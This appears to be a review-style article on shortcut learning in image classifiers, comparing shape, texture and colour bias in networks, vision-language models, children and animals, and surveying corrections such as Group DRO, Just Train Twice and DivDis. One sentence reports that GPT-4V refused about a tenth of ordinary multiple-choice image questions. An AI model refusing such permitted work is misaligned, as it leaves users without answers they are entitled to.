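CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder has about the same shape bias as an ordinary ResNet-50, so training on captions doesn't by itself produce a preference for shape. ViT-22B is larger than ViT-L and was trained on far more pictures, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of size and data. Larger models don't always have a stronger shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of 62% for a CLIP-like model with 5 billion parameters and 57% for a related one with 8 billion.

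The two groups report different shape biases for CLIP with the ViT-L encoder. Jaini and colleagues got 80% when they described each label with one phrase and 57% when they averaged over 80 phrases. Gavrikov and colleagues got between 60% and 61% with both methods. For the single phrase, Jaini and colleagues used "A bad photo of a dog" and Gavrikov and colleagues used "a photo of a dog." This may explain some of the difference, but neither group tested it.

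### Classifiers made from image generators

Stable Diffusion and Imagen are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures using the caption as a guide. To get a label from one of them, Jaini and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. Have the generator remove the noise once for each label, with a prompt that names the label.
3. Compute the squared difference between each result and the original picture.
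4. Repeat this with different amounts of noise and choose the label with the smallest weighted average difference.

A diffusion model labels a cat with elephant skin "cat" if it removes added noise from the picture more accurately with the prompt "cat" than with the prompt "elephant". Parti, which isn't a diffusion model, needs no added noise because it computes the probability of the whole picture given each prompt.

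The idea behind both methods is Bayes' rule. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, then

*p*(label | picture) is proportional to *p*(picture | label)

An ordinary classifier estimates the left side directly, and it can do this from colour alone if colour always predicts the label. A generator estimates the right side, so it has to account for the whole picture. If it gets the colour right but the shape wrong, it still learns from the error in shape. This could protect generators from gradient starvation, though the three models also differ from ordinary classifiers in many other ways.

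The original swan problem would remain for a generator trained only on white swans and black dogs. It would give a black swan a very low probability under either label, and which probability was higher would again depend on the generator's inductive bias.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise explains much of the diffusion models' preference for shape, since noise obscures fine texture more than large outlines. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with similar noise added, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. Adding noise to the test images as well raised it to 78%, but average accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures fell from 57% to 43%.

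Part of the diffusion models' high score may come from the noise in the test procedure rather than from what they learned. Imagen also received the images at only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes some texture. Neither noise nor low resolution explains Parti's 92%, because Parti received images at 256 by 256 pixels without noise. The generators were also trained on less data than ViT-22B, so more training data can't explain their higher scores.

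### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model combines an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a large language model. The language model receives the encoder's output together with the user's question and writes the answer.

Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the 1,200 conflict images in two tasks. In one, the model chose from 16 lettered categories. In the other, it wrote a short description, which a separate program matched to the nearest category.

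| Model | Shape bias, multiple choice | Shape bias, description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 53.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision (Google) | 64.1% | 63.2% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 67.7% |

The average shape bias of the models that could do both tasks was 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for descriptions. GPT-4V's result is hard to interpret because it refused to answer about a tenth of the multiple-choice questions, and 60.4% of its descriptions named none of the categories. Excluding those descriptions raised its shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9%.

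A vision-language model with a CLIP encoder follows shape more often than a ResNet-50 mostly because CLIP's image encoder already does. In 11 comparisons between a complete model and its encoder, the complete model had a higher shape bias in five and a lower one in six, and only four of the differences were statistically significant. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that combining vision with language changes how a model uses visual cues, but the models resemble their encoders more than this conclusion suggests.

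The language model seems to make the choice more decisive. In three models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single option. The conflicting cue rarely came second, as "elephant" would if it ranked just behind "cat". In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases.

### How far a prompt can move the answer

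Users can also tell a vision-language model which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. Asking for texture usually changed the answers more than asking for shape, which often gave similar results to a neutral question.

They then had another language model write new prompts, told it the resulting accuracy and shape bias, and asked it to improve them. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with the neutral question, and the new prompts moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72%. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed. The search used the test images, so these figures may not carry over to other images.

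This is good evidence that the encoder's output retains both cues for at least some images. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its output for a given image is the same whichever cue the user asks for. If a new question changes the answer from "cat" to "elephant", information about both must have reached the language model. In InternVL-Chat, the drop from 68% to 49% corresponds to about 200 of the 1,200 images. For images whose answers never changed, the encoder may have lost the other cue, or the language model may not have used it.

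Changing the image had a much larger effect than changing the question. Adding noise raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to as much as 89.5%, and shuffling small squares of the image lowered it to 8.4%. Each of these changes removes one of the cues, though, while a prompt leaves both in place.

Gavrikov and colleagues also tested prompts on grey images that combined the broad light and dark areas of one photograph with the edges and fine detail of another. When InternVL-Chat was asked a neutral question, 34.5% of the answers that matched either photograph matched the one that supplied the broad areas. The best prompts moved this share only as low as 32.9% and as high as 38.6%. Prompting therefore changes the use of some cues more than others, and results for texture may not apply to colour.

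None of these experiments set colour against shape, because the style-transfer images change colour together with texture and the grey images have no colour. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures don't describe current multimodal models.

The labels in the swan collection could refer to either an animal's kind or its colour, but a user can specify kind by asking "What kind of animal is this?" Shown a black swan, a model that represents both cues could then answer "swan", and still answer "black" when asked about colour.

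### Training a new classifier on pretrained features

The swan problem returns when engineers adapt a pretrained network to a new set of labels. They often freeze the network and train only a new last layer on its activations, called features. If the features contain both colour and shape, the new layer can use either to separate white swans from black dogs.

Suppose the network supplies 40 features, each +1 or −1, of which 10 depend on colour and 30 on shape. As in the two-input classifier, training from zero gives them all the same weight *c*. A black swan then scores −10*c* + 30*c* = 20*c* and is labelled "swan". With 30 colour features and 10 shape features, it scores −20*c* and is labelled "dog". Both classifiers get every training picture right. Pretraining can therefore change the label by supplying more shape features, even though colour and shape predict the labels of the new training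 pictures equally well.

On the textured digits of Park and colleagues, a simple classifier built on fixed systems, some of them pretrained networks, followed texture for nearly every conflict image.

In an appendix to the experiments described earlier, Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They again varied how well the background predicted the type of bird, using training sets of 800 to 1,200 pictures, and tested the network on 400 conflict images.

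The pretrained network still used the background, and relied on it more when the background was more predictive. Changes such as enlarging the bird or blurring the background made the network rely more on the bird, as they had for the networks trained from scratch.

Hermann and colleagues also report that pretraining made the network less dependent on the background. That seems plausible, since ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, but pretraining wasn't the only difference between the networks they compared. They trained all the weights of a ResNet-18 from scratch, but for the pretrained network they used a larger ResNet-50 and adjusted only its last layer.

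Kim and colleagues (2026) froze the features of large vision transformers from two families and trained new last layers for them on ImageNet. The OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP, were pretrained on the captioned images in LAION-2B, and the DINOv2 models were pretrained on LVD-142M. All six models significantly favoured shape on images that show either a contour or a texture. This result doesn't depend on the disputed ratio, but these images contain no conflict between shape and texture. On the style-transfer images, which do contain one, two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no significant preference.

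Making a network larger does not by itself correct for an unwanted correlation in the new labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* describes simple classifiers trained on frozen features to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive" or "smiling". These labels are correlated with gender in the data. Features from larger networks made the predictions more accurate but did not shrink the gap between how often men and women received a label. This doesn't prove that the classifiers used a shortcut, because even a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce the gap in the labels.

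### When fine-tuning changes the whole network

Engineers can also fine-tune a pretrained network by continuing to train all its weights on the new pictures. This can alter the features themselves, including any preference for shape. In Lim and colleagues' Waterbirds test, a pretrained ResNet-18 still correctly labelled fewer than half of the waterbirds on land.

Gavrikov and colleagues report a striking example. A version of CLIP with a ViT-L encoder had a shape bias of 59.8% in zero-shot classification, but only 32.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Multiplying each figure by the share of answers that matched either cue gives the change in the answers themselves:

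| CLIP | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.1% | 33.7% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 26.6% | 56.2% | 17.3% |

The network recognised one cue or the other about as often as before, but now it mostly chose texture. This is only one model, and the labelling method also changed, from comparing pictures with phrases to using ImageNet's categories. Still, the shift is large and fits the earlier evidence that training on ImageNet photographs rewards relying on texture.

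This doesn't always happen. ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ObjectNet, the collection of objects in unusual positions and settings. But it raised accuracy on ImageNet more, so the network became less robust than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

Fine-tuning on the swan collection would do even less to preserve a network's use of shape. A network that ignored shape would make errors on ImageNet's "black swan" category during training, but the swan collection contains only white swans and black dogs, so a network could switch entirely to colour without making any training errors.

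## How do people resolve the same conflict?

People also have a bias towards some features over others. They usually go by shape when they learn a new name for a solid object. But in one experiment, where the colour and shape of a whole figure identified new categories equally well, about half of the people went by colour.

Psychologists use *shape bias* to mean the tendency, in word learning, to extend a new name to objects of the same shape. The term also refers to a score that researchers calculate from conflict images.

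### What counts as a dax

Landau, Smith and Jones introduced the standard test in 1988, with two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012), which adapts the test for a Border Collie, describes it in detail. The experimenter showed each participant a U-shaped wooden object about five centimetres wide and called it a "dax". With the dax still in view, the participant had to say which of two other objects was also a dax. These objects could differ from the original in size, texture (sponge, or wood covered in cloth) or shape.

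Children and adults saw a wooden U, heard a new word for it, and chose whether the word also applied to a U made of sponge or to a wooden object of another shape. As with the black swan, shape supported one answer and another cue, in this case material, supported the other. Both groups tended to choose the object with the same shape. They had never seen the original object or heard the word before, so they could not have learned the answer in advance.

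*Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review of thirty years of this research by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, describes the 1988 samples as small and the statistics as weak by current standards. But later experiments have found the effect many times, and the review treats it as robust.

The result depends on how the question is asked. When researchers showed children soft, deformable objects one at a time and asked "Is this a dax?", the children accepted matches in either shape or material. When they had to choose between a shape match and a material match, they chose the shape match. A forced choice, like a conflict image, shows which cue has more influence, but not whether the other cue has any.

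### Learned from words, or from kinds of thing?

One explanation is that children learn the bias from their vocabulary. Many early nouns, such as "ball", "chair" and "cup", name things that are alike in shape, so a child who knows enough of them may expect the next noun to work the same way. Kucker and colleagues, who include one of the authors of the 1988 study, favour an explanation of this kind and report several findings that support it:

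- The number of words a child says predicts the shape bias better than age does.
- Some children know unusually many names for solid things that are alike in material, such as chalk and ice. These children are less likely to go by shape and more likely to go by material.
- Children who were taught to attend to shape early went on to learn nouns faster outside the laboratory.
- Children who are late to talk often have a weak shape bias, and some go by texture.

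Most of this evidence is correlational, so attention to shape could be helping children learn words, rather than resulting from word learning. The teaching experiments are stronger evidence, but they show only that children can learn the bias from examples, which may not be how they normally learn it.

Comparisons between languages also suggest that experience matters. When English-speaking two-year-olds learn a new object's name, they extend it to things of the same shape, even if the object has eyes or shoes that make it look like an animal. By age three, they extend the name of such an object only to things that match it in both shape and texture. Japanese-speaking children already do this at two, and Japanese grammar distinguishes animate from inanimate things much more consistently than English does.

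A three-year-old who requires an animal to match in both shape and texture uses a rule of the same form as "swan only if both white and swan-shaped". But the experiments varied texture, so they don't show whether a child would reject a black swan because of its colour.

The other explanation is that children believe shape indicates what kind of thing an object is, and use it for names because nouns refer to kinds. Diesendruck and Bloom tested this in the three studies of *How specific is the shape bias*. Three-year-olds chose by shape both when they applied a new name to other objects and when the researchers asked for an object of the same kind without naming anything. Two-year-olds did the same. Children also used shape to decide which objects shared a property relevant to category membership. *The shape of thought*, a review, likewise argues that the bias appears early and is not limited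 to names.

However, *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* (2024) notes that young children don't show the same bias when someone asks them "to find one that matches". The two findings are compatible, because two objects can match in colour without being the same kind of thing. Diesendruck and Bloom's result also doesn't exclude learning from words, because a child could learn from nouns that shape is a good guide to kinds, then use that knowledge when nobody mentions a name. *How children generalize novel nouns* (2024) reports that most researchers accept the shape bias but explain it in different ways.

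Gable, a Border Collie, had learned words for years without acquiring the human bias toward shape. He fetched the right toy for 43 of the 54 names his owner said he knew. After ten minutes with a new object called a "dax", he was given ten choices between an object of the same size and a larger one. He chose the same size every time, including four times when only the larger object had the dax's shape. After 39 days with the dax, he tended to choose by texture.

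van der Zee and colleagues conclude that the human bias comes from the evolutionary history of human vision. That is a lot to infer from one dog. Gable had also learned the names of individual toys, which gave him little reason to discover that differently coloured cups share a name.

### New categories with two cues

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) studied how people and networks learn the same new categories. The paper appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology* after an earlier preprint on bioRxiv.

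Each picture contained 30 to 55 coloured patches, arranged in five straight segments. The segments formed a shape, which was different for each of the five categories. A second cue identified the category too. Depending on the experiment, this cue was the location and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. They saw 300 training pictures for one second each, guessed the category and learned whether they were right. Test pictures came after every 60 training pictures, without feedback. Some contained both cues, some set them against each other, and some contained only one. Taken together, the answers reveal what a person learned:

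| What the person learned | Both cues | Cues in conflict, scored by shape | Shape only | Other cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| The other cue | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |

Unlike the card-sorting test for networks, this design can detect a cue that loses every conflict but still helps when it appears alone.

In the experiments that paired shape with patch location, segment colour or patch size, people relied on shape when both cues were always present in training. They apparently learned nothing about the other cue, because their average accuracy on pictures with only that cue was between 20% and 24%, and guessing would give 20%.

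The result was different in the experiment on overall colour, which is the closest to the swan problem. Of the 25 people, 12 relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. The average scores suggested that people had used both cues, but the individual scores showed these two groups.

The researchers then removed the shape from 20% of the training pictures by scattering the segments, but kept the second cue in all of them. Someone using only shape would now get 84% right, including 4% from guessing one in five of the scattered pictures correctly, while someone using the second cue would get 100%. In the first three experiments, people still relied on shape and were still at chance on the other cue. In the colour experiment, 18 of 25 now relied on colour, up from 13, but with groups this small the increase could easily be due to chance.

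Nobody switched cues during training. People who relied on shape stuck with it even though they kept making mistakes that the other cue could have prevented.

### Visible, but hard to use

Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people missed the other cues only because shape distracted them. They scattered the segments in every picture and trained new groups of ten people, giving each group a single cue.

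| Only cue | Accuracy after 500 training pictures |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Location and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

People still couldn't learn the last two cues, although they could see them well enough. In a pilot study, people could point to where a given patch had been with a median error of a quarter of its width. Telling people which cue to use, showing them examples, giving them three seconds per picture and paying them more did not help.

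Malhotra and colleagues think the difficulty comes from memory. To learn which segment colour goes with a category, a person may have to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with five from the next. With overall colour, they only have to remember one.

The study's main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained it further on 2,000 of the new pictures, and it learned each of the four cues when that cue appeared alone. When shape appeared with another cue, the network relied more on the other cue, and it relied on that cue almost exclusively when shape was missing from a fifth of the training pictures.

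A network trained first on stylised ImageNet pictures made more use of shape, but training it on new labels was enough to override that preference. When the other cue was more reliable, this network followed that cue too, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last one.

The researchers also compared people with a statistical model that they describe as having no prior biases. It counts how often each cue value occurs with each label, starting every count at one, and multiplies the resulting probabilities:

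*p*(label | picture) is proportional to *p*(label) × *p*(colour | label) × *p*(shape | label)

After 100 white swans and 100 black dogs, the model gives swans a probability of 101/102 of being white and 1/102 of being black, and the reverse for dogs. The probabilities for shape follow the same pattern. For a black swan, both labels therefore get the same product, 1/102 × 101/102, so each has a probability of 50%. In three of the four experiments with equally reliable cues, the model also gave the shape's category a probability of about 50% when the cues conflicted.

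This model is a useful comparison, but like any learner that generalises, it has a bias. The researchers gave it a list of cues and built it to treat each cue as contributing separately.

### Do people and networks prefer different things?

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that networks learn whichever cue is most predictive, while people's existing biases constrain what they learn. This seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network can depend more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one.

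The experiments don't conflict, because ease and reliability never pointed to different cues for the network here. It already favoured the non-shape cue when both cues were equally reliable, which suggests that this cue was easier for it. The researchers then made the same cue the more reliable one. To separate the effects of ease and reliability, they would have needed to make shape the more reliable cue and see whether the network switched to it, but the non-shape cue was present in every training picture.

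Their results do show that reliability matters as well as ease, since the network's preference grew stronger when shape became less reliable.

Ease probably matters to people too, but they find different cues easy. A convolutional network can look for a red segment with the same filter at every position, so it doesn't need to remember a list of colours. A person has to remember the colours, but can see how five segments are arranged at a glance. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people look for features that are "less hungry for cognitive resources" and generalise better. In the terms used for networks, shape is more available to people, and like networks they choose an available cue over a more reliable one.

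The network lost its preference for shape when it was trained on the new pictures, while people mostly kept theirs. But people had a lifetime of experience with shapes and saw only 300 training pictures, whereas the network trained on its 2,000 pictures until its loss stopped falling. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch with much more practice, at least to patch size.

### Rats that smelled the colour

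Other animals also solve tasks with whatever cue is easiest for them. *Shortcuts* (2020), an article in the online magazine The Gradient, describes rats at the University of Oxford that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by telling apart slightly different wall colours. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The paints also smelled different, and the rats were using the smell. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats' apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared.

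Colour and smell went together on every wall, just as colour and shape do in the swan collection, and smell was the easier cue for the rats. Using it counted as a shortcut only because the researchers wanted to study vision. People may not have foreseen it because they would not think to solve the task by smell.

The swan problem looks easier than it is because people's bias towards shape matches how they use the word "swan". The same bias would mislead them with a word like "chalk", which refers to a material in any shape. The experiment with overall colour suggests that if people had to learn two unnamed categories only from white swans and black dogs, many would put the black swan with the dogs.

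## How can a classifier be made to answer "swan"?

The most direct way is to train the classifier on black swans labelled "swan" and white dogs labelled "dog", so that only the shape rule fits all the labels. Other methods need less, such as knowing which training pictures are exceptions, knowing where each photograph came from, or having some unlabelled pictures and a handful of labels. But most still need at least a few conflict images, and the original swan collection has none.

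### Changing the pictures

Engineers who can't find photographs of black swans can darken the swans in the photographs they have. They keep the label "swan" on the new pictures because they know that changing a swan's colour doesn't make it a different animal. The original collection doesn't contain this information, so recolouring adds evidence without new photographs.

Converting the photographs to ordinary greyscale would not help, because it preserves the difference in brightness between white and black. The swans would still be light and the dogs dark. Turning a random half of the photographs into negatives would produce dark swans and light dogs, but a network could learn to recognise negatives by their unnatural backgrounds and reverse its colour rule for them. It would then label every training picture correctly and still call a real black swan a dog. Recolouring only the animal avoids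 this, provided the result looks natural.

A network made to ignore colour does worse on tasks where colour matters. For example, it could not tell black swans from white swans if engineers later wanted separate labels for them. Changing the texture of training pictures can also do harm, as when training on stylised pictures made a network less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a method that generates conflict images automatically, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. It works as follows:

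1. An image generator changes a training picture as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, labels the changed picture.
3. If the teacher still gives the original label, the picture joins the training set with that label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

If the classifier relies on colour, the smallest change to a swan image that switches its label from "swan" to "dog" is probably to darken the plumage. The teacher would still label the bird a swan, so the training set would gain a black swan with the correct label. The method can therefore start without any conflict images, but the generator must be able to produce a convincing black swan.

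Engineers can also remove colour information from the network's activations. They estimate the direction in which the activations change with colour, then set every picture's activations to the same value along that direction. To estimate the direction, they need pictures of at least one kind of animal in both black and white, such as dogs.

In the small network from earlier, the lead for "swan" is 3 × colour + 0.5 × shape. Fixing the colour value at 0 leaves only shape, so the network labels a black swan "swan". Fixing it at +1, the value for white, gives a swan a lead of 3.5 and a dog a lead of 2.5, so the network labels everything "swan" until someone retrains its last layer. Delzer and Bender warn that this method can damage the core feature if the two features overlap in the activations. The method also removes the cue for every label, including any for which the cue is useful.

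### Giving the exceptions more weight

Suppose the collection contains 475 white swans and 475 black dogs, with 25 black swans and 25 white dogs as exceptions. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which depends mostly on the 950 white swans and black dogs. The table compares a classifier that gives 95% probability to the label matching the colour with one that gives 75% to the label matching the shape.

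| Classifier | Loss on ordinary pictures | Loss on conflict images | Average loss | Loss of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 95% confident | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Shape, 75% confident | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The colour classifier has the lower average loss, but the shape classifier does far better on its worst group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the worst group's loss:

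max over groups *g* of (1 / *n*_*g*) × Σ loss

where *n*_*g* is the number of training pictures in group *g* and the sum runs over those pictures. In practice, each training step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those with high losses so far.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training picture. It can also fail if the network memorises the 25 black swans, because their training loss then falls to zero without the network learning shape. To prevent this, engineers penalise large weights heavily and stop training early. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, proposes training the features on one part of the data and the last layer on another.

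*Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), avoids labelling the groups in the training set:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training pictures that it labels incorrectly.
3. Train a new network on the full collection, with each of those pictures repeated λ times.

If the first network follows colour, its errors are the 50 conflict images. With λ = 19, these together count as much as the 950 ordinary images. Colour is then right only half the time, so it no longer helps to predict the label. Training of the first network has to stop early because the network would otherwise memorise the conflict images and leave no errors to collect.

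On four image and text datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2% compared with ordinary training, closing three quarters of the gap to Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2%. Liu and colleagues still needed group labels for a small validation set to choose λ and the number of steps.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, keeps the original network's features. Engineers train the network normally, then retrain only its last layer on a set with equal numbers of pictures from every group. Half of the swans in this set are black and half of the dogs are white, so retraining reduces the weight on colour and increases the weight on shape. The smallest group limits the size of the set. If there are only 25 black swans, the set can contain at most 100 pictures, 25 from each of the four groups.

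### What these methods assume

LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice relies on networks learning shortcuts faster than core features, and that last-layer retraining relies on the network learning both, even if it mostly uses the shortcut. They consider both assumptions far from trivial and say neither yet has a theoretical justification, though their own XOR theorem supports the first in one simple model.

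Both assumptions can fail. If the first network learns shape as quickly as colour, its errors will include few black swans. They are also likely to include mislabelled pictures, such as a white swan labelled "dog", and the second network would be trained on each such mistake 19 times. Last-layer retraining does little if the features contain hardly any information about shape, as with Hermann and Lampinen's networks that relied only on the easy cue.

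All three methods also have nothing to work with in the original collection:

- *Group DRO.* The groups of black swans and white dogs are empty, so the worst group is either the white swans or the black dogs. The colour classifier has a loss of only 0.05 on both.
- *Just Train Twice.* A network that follows colour makes no errors, so the second round of training is the same as the first. If it stops early enough to make errors, they will be ordinary pictures that happened to be difficult, such as a swan in deep shade.
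- *Last-layer retraining.* With no black swans, a set with equal numbers from every group contains no pictures at all.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) confirms this for Group DRO and Just Train Twice, using Shah's task of digits joined to photographs. When digit and photograph always agreed in training, neither method did better than random guessing on new pictures in which the two varied independently.

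### How much do the corrections help?

Fazla and Hashemi propose a remedy that needs no group labels but still depends on conflict images. They use two networks to choose which training images to keep.

The first network is meant to learn only the shortcut. After each pass through the data, each picture gets a weight of e^(−loss / median loss), so a picture with no loss has a weight of 1 and one with five times the median loss has a weight of 0.007. Pictures that the network already labels correctly therefore influence its training more and more, which strengthens its preference for colour.

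The second network learns what the first one missed. During training, Fazla and Hashemi add the logarithms of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores. With two labels, if the first network gives a black swan a 1% probability of being a swan, the second has to score "swan" 4.6 higher than the other label just to make them equally likely. The first network already gives a white swan a high probability of being a swan, so the second learns little from it.

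The two networks' average losses over training indicate how difficult the shortcut and the core feature are in each picture. The method first selects pictures whose shortcut is difficult, which should mostly be conflict images, then fills the remaining places with ordinary pictures. A new network trains on this selection in the normal way.

The table shows worst-group accuracy when the selection contains 10% of the training pictures. Fazla and Hashemi took the Waterbirds and coloured-digit results for Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining from other papers, so small differences there may come from different training settings. MetaShift and UrbanCars are also image collections with known shortcuts.

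| Method | Group labels needed for | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced labels | nothing | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.0% | 74.0% | | |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | nothing | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

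The coloured digits are the hardest test, because colour matches the label in 99.5% of the training pictures. The new method does best on that test and about as well as the older methods on Waterbirds. However, its average accuracy there is 92.8%, compared with 98.0% for ordinary training.

Much of the benefit may come from balancing the groups. When Fazla and Hashemi used group labels to pick equal numbers of pictures at random from each group, again keeping 10% of the pictures, worst-group accuracy was 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars. The new method's main advantage on these two datasets is finding a suitable selection without the labels.

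Delzer and Bender made the problem harder by using only 800 training pictures, with eight in each conflict group. They tested five corrections on several tasks:

- *Squares.* The network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background.
- *Smiling.* The shortcut was how opaque a watermark was.
- *Blond hair.* The shortcut was gender.
- *Cancer in tissue samples.* The shortcut was a difference in colour between two hospitals.

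The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies.

| Correction | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 57.5% | 73.1% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Removing the shortcut's direction | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction | 79.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% |
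| Adding generated conflict images | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% |

With so few exceptions to the shortcut, retraining the last layer barely helped on two of the tasks. Adding generated pictures helped most on three, but it did not change average group accuracy in another version of the cancer task, where the shortcut was spread unevenly between the labels.

These results are probably somewhat biased towards the generated pictures. Bender helped develop that method, and the researchers applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although engineers normally use it from the start of training. They also had only two validation pictures for each conflict group, which they describe as too few to choose training settings reliably.

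Finding the groups can be difficult too. Delzer and Bender tried to find them by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each answer. This worked well for the squares but not for blond hair, where the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender.

A few human labels can make this much easier. *SpurCon* (2026) uses ten annotated pictures per group to estimate the shortcut in the rest. On Waterbirds, its scores ranked a picture with a given background above one with the other background 95.4% of the time. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proposes finding the groups without any labels, and reports results competitive with the strongest comparable methods on most of its benchmarks.

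### Cues that stay reliable from place to place

Photographs often come from several places, and a shortcut may be more reliable in some than in others. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses these differences to look for features that have the same relation to the label in every place, or environment.

Suppose colour is right for 90% of the animals on one farm and 70% on another, while shape is always right, and each farm has as many swans as dogs. A white animal then has a 90% chance of being a swan on the first farm and a 70% chance on the second. Of the two cues, only shape therefore gives a single prediction that is best on both farms.

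IRM learns a representation φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a label. It minimises the total loss over all environments while requiring *w* to be the best possible classifier for φ in each environment separately. Colour fails this condition because each farm would need a different *w*.

IRM therefore needs environments that differ in how reliably colour predicts the label. If both farms have only white swans and black dogs, colour predicts the label perfectly on both, so it passes the test as well as shape does, and recording which farm each photograph came from doesn't help.

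A combination of unreliable cues can also pass the test if there are too few environments. Suppose the background is a third cue, right 70% of the time on the first farm and 90% on the second, with errors unrelated to those of colour. When colour and background both point to "swan", the animal is a swan in

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 95%

of cases on either farm. If a network records only whether the two cues agree, and on which label, disagreement leaves a probability of 50% on both farms. This feature has the same relation to the label everywhere, although both of its parts are shortcuts. If shape is always right, the network has no need for it. But if some labels are wrong, so that shape is right only 85% of the time, adding the shortcuts lowers the loss and IRM's condition doesn't exclude them. A third farm where both cues are right 60% of the time would expose the problem.

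Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmarks of methods for handling changed conditions have had mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matched or outperformed the leading methods.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues accept that several rules fit the training pictures, and try to find more than one. Their method, DivDis, needs unlabelled pictures that include conflict images. In the swan problem, somebody would have to supply photographs of all four kinds of animal but would not have to label them.

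DivDis trains one network with two or more heads, which are separate final parts that each produce a label. Every head has to label the training pictures correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, DivDis pushes the heads towards giving statistically independent answers by minimising their mutual information:

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × log₂[ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ]

where *a* and *b* are the answers of two heads and the sum runs over all pairs of answers. *I* is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Merely rewarding disagreement could produce a head that gives the opposite answer to another on every unlabelled picture, even though both use the same feature. Their mutual information would still be high, because each answer would determine the other.

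The table gives *I* for pairs of the four rules that fit the swan collection, when the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of picture.

| Rules of the two heads | Pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and colour | 0% | 1 bit |
| Colour or shape, with either mixed rule | 25% | 0.31 bits |
| The two mixed rules | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| Colour and shape | 50% | 0 |

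DivDis therefore favours one colour head and one shape head, although the two mixed rules disagree just as often. It then chooses between the heads using a person's labels for the pictures on which they disagree most. One black swan labelled "swan" is enough to choose the shape head.

DivDis got over 75% right on the digits and photographs, where ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice had done no better than chance. When Lee and colleagues also removed all the conflict images from the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for DivDis but only 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Choosing the better of those two networks raised it only to 36.0%, so the networks must have been too similar for the choice to matter.

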